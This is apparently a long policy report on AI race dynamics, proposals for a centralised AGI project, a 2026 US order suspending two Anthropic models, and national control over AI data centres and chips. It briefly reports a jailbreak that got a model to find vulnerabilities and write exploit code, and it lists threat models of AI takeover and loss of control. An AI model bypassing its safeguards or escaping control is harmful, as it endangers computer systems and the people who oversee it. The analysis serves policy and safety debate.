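Competitors can sometimes restrain themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI capabilities to let safety research and institutions catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In its model, each firm continually chooses how fast to develop AI, while the level of capability that society can handle safely rises steadily. Two equally advanced firms may both pause while they are only moderately above the safe level, but race if they go far beyond it. It is also possible that both simply race, even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

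This kind of restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. But ignorance of capabilities was the safest condition in the 2013 model, because the teams chose only once and never had to check whether a rival was keeping to a slower pace.

### Would a race with China justify a merger?

A single Western project would still have a Chinese competitor, and many advocates want such a project for that reason. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI is against a state's own interests, even if that state is likely to win.

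A supporter of racing might assume the following payoffs for two states. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

They first reduce the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing increases several largely independent risks. An AI might take over, or its owner might use it to dominate everyone else. A rival might start a war to prevent that. Rapid change might overwhelm institutions, or people might gradually hand so much to AI that they lose control. Better technical methods for aligning AI directly address only the risk of an AI takeover. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because a test that reveals a danger does little to help a developer that cannot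 stop without falling behind. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it.

Next they lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3. Reaching AGI first may not bring lasting dominance, because rivals can steal the weights, train on the leader's outputs or sabotage its data centres. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. The game is now a stag hunt, in which each state does best by holding back if it expects the other to do the same.

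The last change is the most debatable, because it assumes that rival states can reach and enforce an agreement. Even with the final payoffs, a state that expects its opponent to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so mutual distrust can still produce a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose inspections and sanctions to build confidence. They are less sure about deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its project, which could escalate into war.

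Their argument weakens the case for merging companies to beat China, but it also suggests a different reason to have few projects. Inspectors checking an agreement would have fewer organisations to watch, and each government would have to make fewer companies comply.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation helps to separate these arguments. If each of N equally capable developers independently causes a disaster with probability p, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If somebody who wants unchecked power must capture every developer, and captures each independently with probability q, the chance of success is q^N. The total risk is roughly the sum of the two, if both outcomes are equally bad and we ignore the small chance that both occur.

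These probabilities are purely illustrative:

| Assumptions | One developer | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1%, q = 20% | 21% | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| p = 10%, q = 5% | 15% | 27.1% | 41.0% |
| p = 10%, q = 5%, but all disasters have one shared cause | 15% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| p = 1%, q = 20%, but whoever captures one captures all | 21% | 23.0% | 24.9% |
| q = 20%, with p at 1% for one developer, 3% each for three and 5% each for five | 21% | 9.5% | 22.7% |
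| p = 10%, q = 5%, and each developer prevents half of every other's disasters | 15% | 7.3% | 3.1% |

In the first row, capture is the main danger. Three developers make it very unlikely, and a fourth or fifth increases the risk of accident by more than it reduces the risk of capture. In the second row, accidents are the main danger and one developer is best. As long as both probabilities are below 50%, adding a second developer reduces the total risk exactly when q is larger than p. People who fear a coup more than an accident will therefore tend to favour several developers, and they and those who disagree can both be reasoning correctly from different estimates.

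Either result may not hold if the risks from different developers are correlated. If all developers use the same flawed training method, they will fail together or not at all, so adding developers doesn't make a disaster more likely. If one president can take over every company by decree, or one developer is too far ahead for the others to resist, adding companies doesn't protect against capture.

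The fifth row adds racing by letting each developer's risk rise with the number of competitors. Three developers are still much safer than one, but five are slightly worse. Two would be best, at 8.0%. If risk rose more steeply, one could be best.

The strongest argument for having several developers is that they might check one another. With p at 10% and q at 5%, two developers become safer than one if each can prevent about a quarter of the other's disasters. A central disagreement is whether they could. Supporters of several projects say that one responsible developer could discover how to build safe AI, share the method and use its own systems to contain others. Opponents think attack is easier than defence, so a single dangerous AI could do irreparable harm however many good ones existed. Companies can realistically check each other's products for faults today, but stopping an escaped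 superhuman AI is much more speculative.

### Making a single project safer

A government can change more than the number of developers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out how to reduce the risks if the United States merges its developers, but takes no position on whether it should.

Her design is meant to make stopping easy. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people. The project would also have to stop at fixed points, including before training, before using a new model internally and before giving it wider access to other systems. At each point, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is acceptably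 safe. A board of technical experts would have to approve the safety case by a supermajority.

Congress would give the board binding authority. Separate teams would audit the project's safety work and estimate the risk of catastrophe, so the people building the models would not assess their own work. Another group, separate from the builders, would track China's progress, because exaggerated reports of a close race could lead the project to take needless risks.

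Hastings-Woodhouse sees one clear advantage for the project over competing companies. It could set a single threshold for pausing without fear that a less careful American rival would overtake it. She notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards in that situation. She also accepts that nobody may know how to write a convincing safety case for very advanced AI, in which case the rules would delay AGI. A government that had created the project to beat China would be under great pressure to waive them.

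The design does more to prevent accidents than to prevent capture. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside her paper's scope, although she recommends planning for an attempted coup by people within the project, with responses including emergency shutdowns or military intervention. Those would be little help if the president, who commands the military, was behind the coup. Her main model for the board is a nuclear safety body whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three of its five seats going to one party. This limit offers some protection, but a president whose party controls the Senate could still fill a majority of the seats with allies. In the first row of the table, a single project that never had an accident would still have to cut its risk of capture from 20% to below 4% to be as safe as three developers.

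Congress could apply much of this design without merging the companies. Forethought suggests that several companies might need a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. That body could pause them all at once, which would limit both racing and the unilateralist's curse. Someone who captured the body could block a rival's next model, but would still have to take over the companies to control their existing models.

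## What can a country do if a foreign government can cut off its AI?

A government that can order a company to switch off a model can cut off the company's foreign customers too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that made two of Anthropic's models unavailable worldwide for more than two weeks. Users in allied countries had no warning. Few of those countries could build a frontier model, so their realistic options are to keep a weaker model that nobody abroad can switch off, and to give the US government reasons not to cut them off again.

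### The order and its withdrawal

Ten days before the order, on 2 June, the White House had taken a gentler approach, issuing an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models before release. According to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, the executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Around the same time, Anthropic announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to Mythos, its most advanced model.

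Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, and that Friday it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

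A second letter, on 26 June, let approved American organisations and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company was still coordinating with the government about access for its other American and foreign Mythos partners. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos after the licence requirement ended.

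The order did less damage than it might have, because the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days and its users could go back to Opus 4.8. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, and CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between the United States and Europe, thinks the order hurt people who defend computer networks. An order covering a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would do far more harm.

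### The American security case

American officials had a serious reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 is the same model, only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

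David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both his account and the company's. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior official told Politico that the government had used export controls only as "a last resort", after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

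Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. These results are the best public evidence of what the jailbreak added, but they come from the company whose product was at stake. On 12 June officials also had to judge whether one narrow bypass might lead to a broader one. A short suspension while specialists checked would have been defensible.

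Restricting access by nationality is harder to defend. As written, the order left American criminals free to use the jailbreak but shut out British and Japanese security teams. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the order. A narrower remedy was also possible. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging such risks, which leaves officials with only blunt tools. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law to set the procedure and the standard of evidence.

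Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He is probably right, since the dispute was between the US government and an American company and had little to do with the countries that lost access. But this also means that friendly relations with the United States did not protect those countries.

### Can answering a question be an export?

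Export controls usually apply to things that cross a border, such as chips or blueprints. According to Rozenshtein, the June order was the first to use them to control access to an AI model. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the servers and only an answer reaches France. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes the difficulty as applying rules written for separate transfers to a continuously available service.

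The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Nvidia had received such letters about its chip sales to China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis weak. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. It also treated letting a foreigner in the United States use the model as a "release" of the technology, which the law counts as an export to that person's home country. The department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

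The department could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. However, engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with a lot of effort, and the rules on release still do not cover finished programs.

Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department lifted it. Foreign governments would be unwise to count on winning such a case. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. If it became law, it would largely remove the strongest objection to the June order.

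The government may not need a formal order. In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, and accounts differ on how much choice it had. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) says OpenAI acted at the government's request. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says at one point that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" OpenAI, and at another that it "barred" the company from releasing the model publicly.

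The result for a customer in Brazil was the same whether the government issued an order or made a request. But with a request, there is no order to challenge in court and there are no published reasons. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the 2 June framework can be now that companies have seen what happened to Anthropic.

### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Farrell and Newman use the term "weaponised interdependence" for coercion through the hubs of global economic networks, such as the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier AI now fits this pattern, because a few companies in one or two countries control everyone else's access to the best models.

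The events of June only partly fit the idea of coercion, which involves a demand, because there is no sign that Washington wanted anything from the countries it cut off. Washington also cut off its own citizens, because Anthropic couldn't tell a French user from an American one. A payment network, by contrast, can identify the bank sending each message, so a state can exclude one country's banks and leave the others alone. The order therefore also hurt the United States, where, as Rozenshtein points out, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

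That protection may not last. If AI companies start checking their users' nationality, Washington could cut off a single country with much less harm to itself. The exemptions of 26 June showed that officials could restore access selectively. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to attach conditions to access. The United States did this with the United Arab Emirates, which accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for an AI partnership.

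Monitoring users is easier than excluding them. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. If a foreign ministry used the model, a company subject to American law would hold the ministry's last 30 days of questions.

China has a similar power over future models, because it can forbid its companies to publish them. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing might do so if, for example, somebody used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. ORF Middle East, a research institute, thinks Beijing has signalled that companies can no longer restructure through Singapore to put a model developed in China beyond the reach of Chinese regulators. Countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models in case Washington cuts them off therefore depend on Beijing to keep allowing the publication of new ones. They could also face American pressure not to use these models.

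### The comparison with GPS

Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its satellite navigation system, GPS, less accurate. Even after that, it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even allies will duplicate a service if they cannot be sure of keeping access to it.

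They think American promises about AI are even less credible, because the models belong to private companies with obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. But shareholders also want foreign revenue, which gives the companies a strong reason to resist a cut-off. In June, the government overrode that commercial interest.

The comparison with satellite navigation helps explain why countries want an alternative, but it is less useful for showing how they could get one. What a navigation system has to do stays fairly constant. Once Galileo could locate users to within a few metres, Europe had most of what it needed and mainly had to maintain it. A frontier model, however, falls behind within months. If the cost of the most expensive training runs keeps doubling every year, as Poleg's figures suggest it has since 2023, a country that matched the frontier with a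 $500 million run today would need to spend $16 billion on a run to match it in five years.

A fallback is easier to get for AI than for satellite navigation, because any country can download a recent open-weight model for free. Europe had no option to acquire even a slightly older GPS constellation for free.

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Academic papers and open-source software spread the methods anyway, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Even if controls on AI fail in the same way, other countries may still need to prepare for them. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that controls can do harm while they are failing, since a country shut out for even a year or two during rapid progress would fall well behind.

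### What a small state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski think only the United States and China have a credible path to an independent frontier model. They put the working size of a frontier computing cluster in 2026 at 100,000 chips, which would cost $3–5 billion and need about 130–180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, Britain's leading public AI supercomputer, needs roughly 5 megawatts. A country building its own frontier model would also have to keep reinvesting as costs rose, and it would need researchers who knew the leading companies' unpublished methods.

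Improvements in algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can usually build something like last year's model. By the time it does, the leaders will have better models.

Instead, Woodward and Rogoyski propose four cheaper kinds of sovereignty. Their costs are only orders of magnitude.

| What a state would pay for | Rough cost | What it protects against |
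|---|---|---|
| Domestic inference: servers under national control, running open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of access to a foreign model |
| Control of data: national authority over the data that AI systems use, and legal power to audit them | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive information |
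| Adapted national models: open-weight models fine-tuned for local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by commercial developers |
| Evaluation: people and facilities to test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use the models available |

Running models inside the country is the most direct protection against a cut-off. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 chips, many more than the 18 needed to hold its weights. At the $34,000 per chip assumed earlier for the Kenyan university, 64 chips would cost about $2.2 million. Thirty such installations would cost about $65 million, before buildings, networking, electricity and staff. The estimate in the table therefore looks reasonable for ministries, hospitals and a power grid. That amount would not buy enough capacity to replace commercial AI across a whole economy,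 so most private companies would still be exposed to a cut-off.

A state also has to prepare for switching from one AI model to another. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to encourage organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to have an open-weight model in reserve. Organisations should keep that model's weights on their own machines, because a download site can close as suddenly as a commercial service. For work critical to security, they should regularly practise the switch. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told US security agencies to use a range of suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

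These measures do not guarantee access. Britain has strong researchers, growing public computing capacity and an AI Security Institute that helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but British users still lost Fable 5 in June. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such a country's remaining problem is mainly diplomatic, and that it should negotiate for advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

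### Why an older model is a minimum for cyber defence

Defenders can do much of their work without the best model. Cheaper models can sort through system logs, decide which patches to install first and review ordinary code. Woodward and Rogoyski call an older model "a floor, not parity", because it becomes inadequate when attackers have a model that can find flaws it would miss.

The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never got the target to run code the model had chosen, the most serious kind of exploit. The best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41.

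A ministry that had only Kimi K3 might therefore leave open a security hole that a better-equipped attacker could use. The attacker could be a state with its own frontier model, or a criminal who had jailbroken a commercial one. But the test measured attacking ability, which is only indirect evidence about defence. The testers also switched off the closed models' external safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance.

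Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, so for many countries losing access to frontier models would not yet be the main danger. Woodward and Rogoyski think a poor country would almost certainly gain more security by spending a pound on fixing these failings than on training a model. They are concerned about where AI capabilities are heading. According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the leading public models could barely get started on a simulated attack on a company at the beginning of one eighteen-month period, but could complete more than half of it by the end.

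### Four scenarios for middle powers

How much a country should spend on a fallback depends partly on how much worse the fallback is. Winter-Levy and his colleagues base their advice to middle powers on four scenarios. The scenarios differ in two uncertain factors, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is their term for the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

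In **Chokepoint World**, progress is fast, and one company or a small group pulls far ahead of the rest and learns to stop competitors from copying its models through distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the motive and the means to restrict access to its best AI. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the June restrictions as an early sign of this world. A middle power's best protection may be to control something the frontier developers need, as the Netherlands does through ASML, so that Washington hesitates to cut it off.

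The other scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die and Adopt for Advantage. Their names suggest which of the remaining combinations each one matches, and the two variables indicate what a country would need in each scenario.

**Tiered Access** fits a world in which AI progresses slowly and the best models are far ahead of the alternatives. Those models would be hard to replace but slow to change, so a negotiated right to use one would keep its value for years. Close alignment with a superpower would be tempting. Chatham House says it gives countries advanced technology quickly and without the cost of developing it, but leaves them few options if the superpower's priorities change.

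If progress were fast and the gap between the best models and widely available ones were small, as **Transform or Die** implies, almost any country could get a model close to the best, so a cut-off would do limited damage. Countries would be more likely to suffer because their companies, schools and public services changed too slowly. They would therefore do better to invest in domestic inference and help with adoption than in a national frontier project.

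**Adopt for Advantage** suggests slow progress and a small gap, which would be the most comfortable world for a middle power. Good models would be cheap, and it would have time to learn how to use them. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That argument seems strongest in this world.

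In late 2026 the world looks closest to fast progress with a small gap, since the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by about four months. But if progress speeds up, the same four-month delay will mean a larger difference in what the models can do, and the world could move towards Chokepoint World.

Winter-Levy and colleagues consider leverage over the supply chain valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where the risks to middle powers are greatest. But few countries have any, and it takes a long time to acquire. Taiwan, for example, began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s. A country with leverage can also be vulnerable to another country's. ASML relies on American suppliers for some components, so a Dutch threat to withhold its machines would invite retaliation.

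Countries without a company like ASML can discourage a cut-off in other ways. Forethought suggests hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, buying shares in the AI companies once they are listed, and adopting frontier AI so widely that the companies cannot afford to lose the business. Widespread adoption is risky, though, because the country would lose more if it were cut off. It also relies on the companies lobbying Washington, which may not work, since in June Washington acted against the interests of one of the largest US AI companies.

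Middle powers could also pool their money to build a frontier model. Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, told Reed in an interview recorded on 19 June, a week after the order, that the idea was promising but probably would not happen. As a second-best strategy, he advises each country to specialise in whatever it expects to stay scarce if intelligence becomes abundant. He concedes that the United States would still have more leverage than the specialising country, and an incentive to build up its own industry until it no longer needed that country.

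## Who gains control when data centres are spread across countries and towns?

The government hosting a data centre can tax the site, inspect it, cut off its electricity or seize it. But the owner may be foreign, the company running the servers may answer to another government, and the United States may decide whether Nvidia can ship new chips there. Building data centres in more countries and towns therefore tends to spread the power to stop AI systems, while the powers to build, change, observe and copy them often stay with the same companies.

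### Land, owner, law and chips

The $3.54 billion Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud shows that many parties can have some control over one "sovereign" site. CNAS lists a department of the emirate's government as the project's sponsor and owner. Oracle, an American company, runs the cloud service. The Emirati AI company G42 and its subsidiary Core42 provide the underlying infrastructure, and Nvidia supplied more than 4,000 chips.

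One aim of the project is to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate, but under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can require an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. The American government could also try to make Oracle suspend the service, much as its order in June led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Saudi Arabia is buying chips through Humain, a government-backed company that plans to acquire 600,000 from Nvidia and needs American permission to import them. CEO Insights India's *U.S. Authorises Export of Advanced Semiconductors to Saudi and UAE* reports that the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for Humain, about 6% of that total, subject to security and reporting requirements. Washington can limit how many servers Humain has, even if it cannot easily switch them off when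 Humain runs them itself.

Public bodies play a larger part in Europe. A public supercomputing institute will run the machines at 1HealthAI, a planned $97 million computing centre in Galicia, with money from Spain, the region and the European Union. The European Commission also wants up to five much bigger "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, the same number Woodward and Rogoyski give for a frontier cluster in 2026. European owners and operators would protect a gigafactory from an order to a foreign cloud company, but its chips would almost certainly be American designs.

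Kenya could end up with limited control over a data centre on its own land. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced plans for a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, which G42 would build and Microsoft would use to run its cloud service. A Kenyan university that rented servers there would have them under Kenyan jurisdiction and would probably get a faster connection, but it would still depend on an American company and an Emirati one.

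| Site | Owner or sponsor | Operator | Who could interrupt the service quickly | Who could limit its growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi cloud | Abu Dhabi government | Oracle | UAE, Oracle, United States | UAE, United States |
| Humain's planned sites | Saudi-backed company | Humain, if it runs them itself | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia, United States |
| A European gigafactory | European public and private investors | A European company or public body | Host country | Host country, United States |
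| Olkaria, as announced | G42 | Microsoft | Kenya, G42, Microsoft, United States | Kenya, G42, Microsoft, United States |

An order to an operator can interrupt a service within hours, but a ban on chip sales works much more slowly because chips already delivered keep running. SK Telecom, a South Korean company, bought its own Nvidia H200 chips and used between 1,024 and 1,536 of them for about 73 days to train A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters. It then published the weights. If the United States had banned further sales to South Korea the next day, SK Telecom would still have had the model and the machines to run it.

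### How much independence do national projects buy?

CNAS counts 184 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries. The share of national infrastructure and model projects that disclosed at least one foreign partner fell from 69% when CNAS first published its index in April 2026 to 63% in the August update. Four-fifths of the projects with a disclosed foreign partner, or about half of all the national infrastructure and model projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects, down from the 52% that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes from the earlier version of the index.

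The fall may not mean that countries are becoming more independent. About half of the projects added since January disclose no foreign partner, but some of these may not have chosen their suppliers yet. The entry for 1HealthAI, for example, doesn't specify any chips. If 1HealthAI buys from Nvidia or AMD, an apparently European project will depend on an American supplier.

Counting projects also makes the spread look wider than it is. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, and 40% of the countries in the index have only one project.

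CNAS concludes that building a national data centre to escape American cloud companies "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". It is right about where the dependence moves, but the shift can still be worthwhile. A country that depends on Nvidia for replacement chips has years to adjust to a cut-off, while a customer of a foreign cloud company may have no warning. A chip supplier also does not routinely see what users ask, whereas a cloud operator may be able to inspect the machines.

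Some of this spread is within countries. CNAS found as many new projects by states, regions and cities in the first half of 2026 as in the previous three years combined, including projects in Bavaria and the Indian states of Tamil Nadu and Odisha. This could ease the worry that a national AI programme would leave one ministry in charge of everything. A state government with its own servers can run a model that the national government hasn't approved, though it is still subject to national law and buys its chips from the same few companies.

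### American chip rules since January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who may receive advanced American chips. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the rule required licences for such chips worldwide and introduced controls on the weights of closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it.

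According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule offered countries and companies access to the most advanced American models and the large clusters needed to train them if they accepted safety and security measures. Data-centre operators could seek a standing approval to build abroad instead of applying for a licence each time.

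Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded most of it, although people often describe the 2025 announcement as the repeal. For those eighteen months, companies planning data centres abroad had to guess which parts of the old guidance still applied and what would replace the rest.

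Meanwhile, in January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. In May BIS reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a site elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces that requirement to November 2023.

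The UAE got the best terms. Since 10 July, its government and approved companies have been able to receive AI chips there without a licence. Freifeld of Reuters reports that the approved companies include G42, Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI. No other country in the Middle East, including Israel, has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

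In return, the UAE promised to prevent the diversion of American technology and reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Approval is specific to each organisation, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The US government decides which organisations are on the list, and an Emirati company that is not on it cannot use the approval. The UAE has gained a great deal of computing power this way but has little freedom to share it with China.

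### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips has been able to rent them in another country. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

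A BIS rule on renting computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the limits as covering data centres in the embargoed countries. By Morrison Foerster's account, they apply to data centres anywhere and depend on who the customers are.

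"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is about 760 H100s. That many could run eleven installations of Kimi K3 at the 64 chips each that Moonshot recommends, but they are less than 1% of a 100,000-chip frontier cluster. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips abroad to use good models, but not to train a frontier model.

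An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing its customers among several buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. American control also continues after the sale. If a Malaysian operator starts renting to a Chinese company years after its chips arrived, it may need a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", a threat that works because they will eventually want new chips.

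The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exclusion if their suppliers report the sales. A supplier would need a licence to sell Nvidia's best chips to the Malaysian state of Sarawak, which has its own sovereign AI project, but could sell them to Amazon for a data centre nearby under the exclusion.

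This difference has a reasonable security rationale, since Washington can supervise and punish American companies more easily than foreign ones. But it means the rule favours spreading American-owned data centres abroad over spreading ownership itself. The November rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights. American policy now relies more on controlling the machines, although the June order showed that officials can restrict a model in other ways.

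### Carnegie's case for building in democracies

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, examines what would persuade companies to build AI data centres in democracies. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2% of American GDP. Yet all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major AI data centres in operation.

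The paper's financial model estimates the return on a data centre in different countries, based on construction and equipment costs, running costs, revenue, taxes and how long the project takes. Its main finding is that speed matters more than cheap electricity or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million during its lifetime, more than 5% of its total value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost about 60% as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on servers about a third as much.

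Most of the money spent on a data centre goes on computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference to the total. But a year's delay leaves a very expensive investment earning nothing while the owner's competitors are already selling.

On this model, the UAE and the United States are the most attractive places to build, largely because their major projects move fastest. Germany comes last. The ranking is sensitive to project speed. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If projects in India were a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. If war delayed projects in the UAE by eighteen months, it would fall to fourth.

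Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to pool their sites, electricity, capital and supply chains, because even the United States can't build all the world's AI infrastructure alone. They argue that the countries hosting this infrastructure will influence who controls AI and what values AI reflects. They also expect a race led by authoritarian governments to be more dangerous, because such governments suppress dissent and hide failures.

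The economic findings are more convincing than the claim about values. New Carlisle hosts one of the largest AI sites in the world, but its residents have no say in how Anthropic trains Claude. A national government can do more, since it can regulate companies on its territory and may be able to demand a share of the computing power in return for permission to build. But if Italy hosted a data centre for an American developer, the developer would still choose the training data and decide who could use the model. The argument is stronger as a reason for democracies to keep large sites out of authoritarian countries, where the government could seize a site and use its chips for surveillance or weapons.

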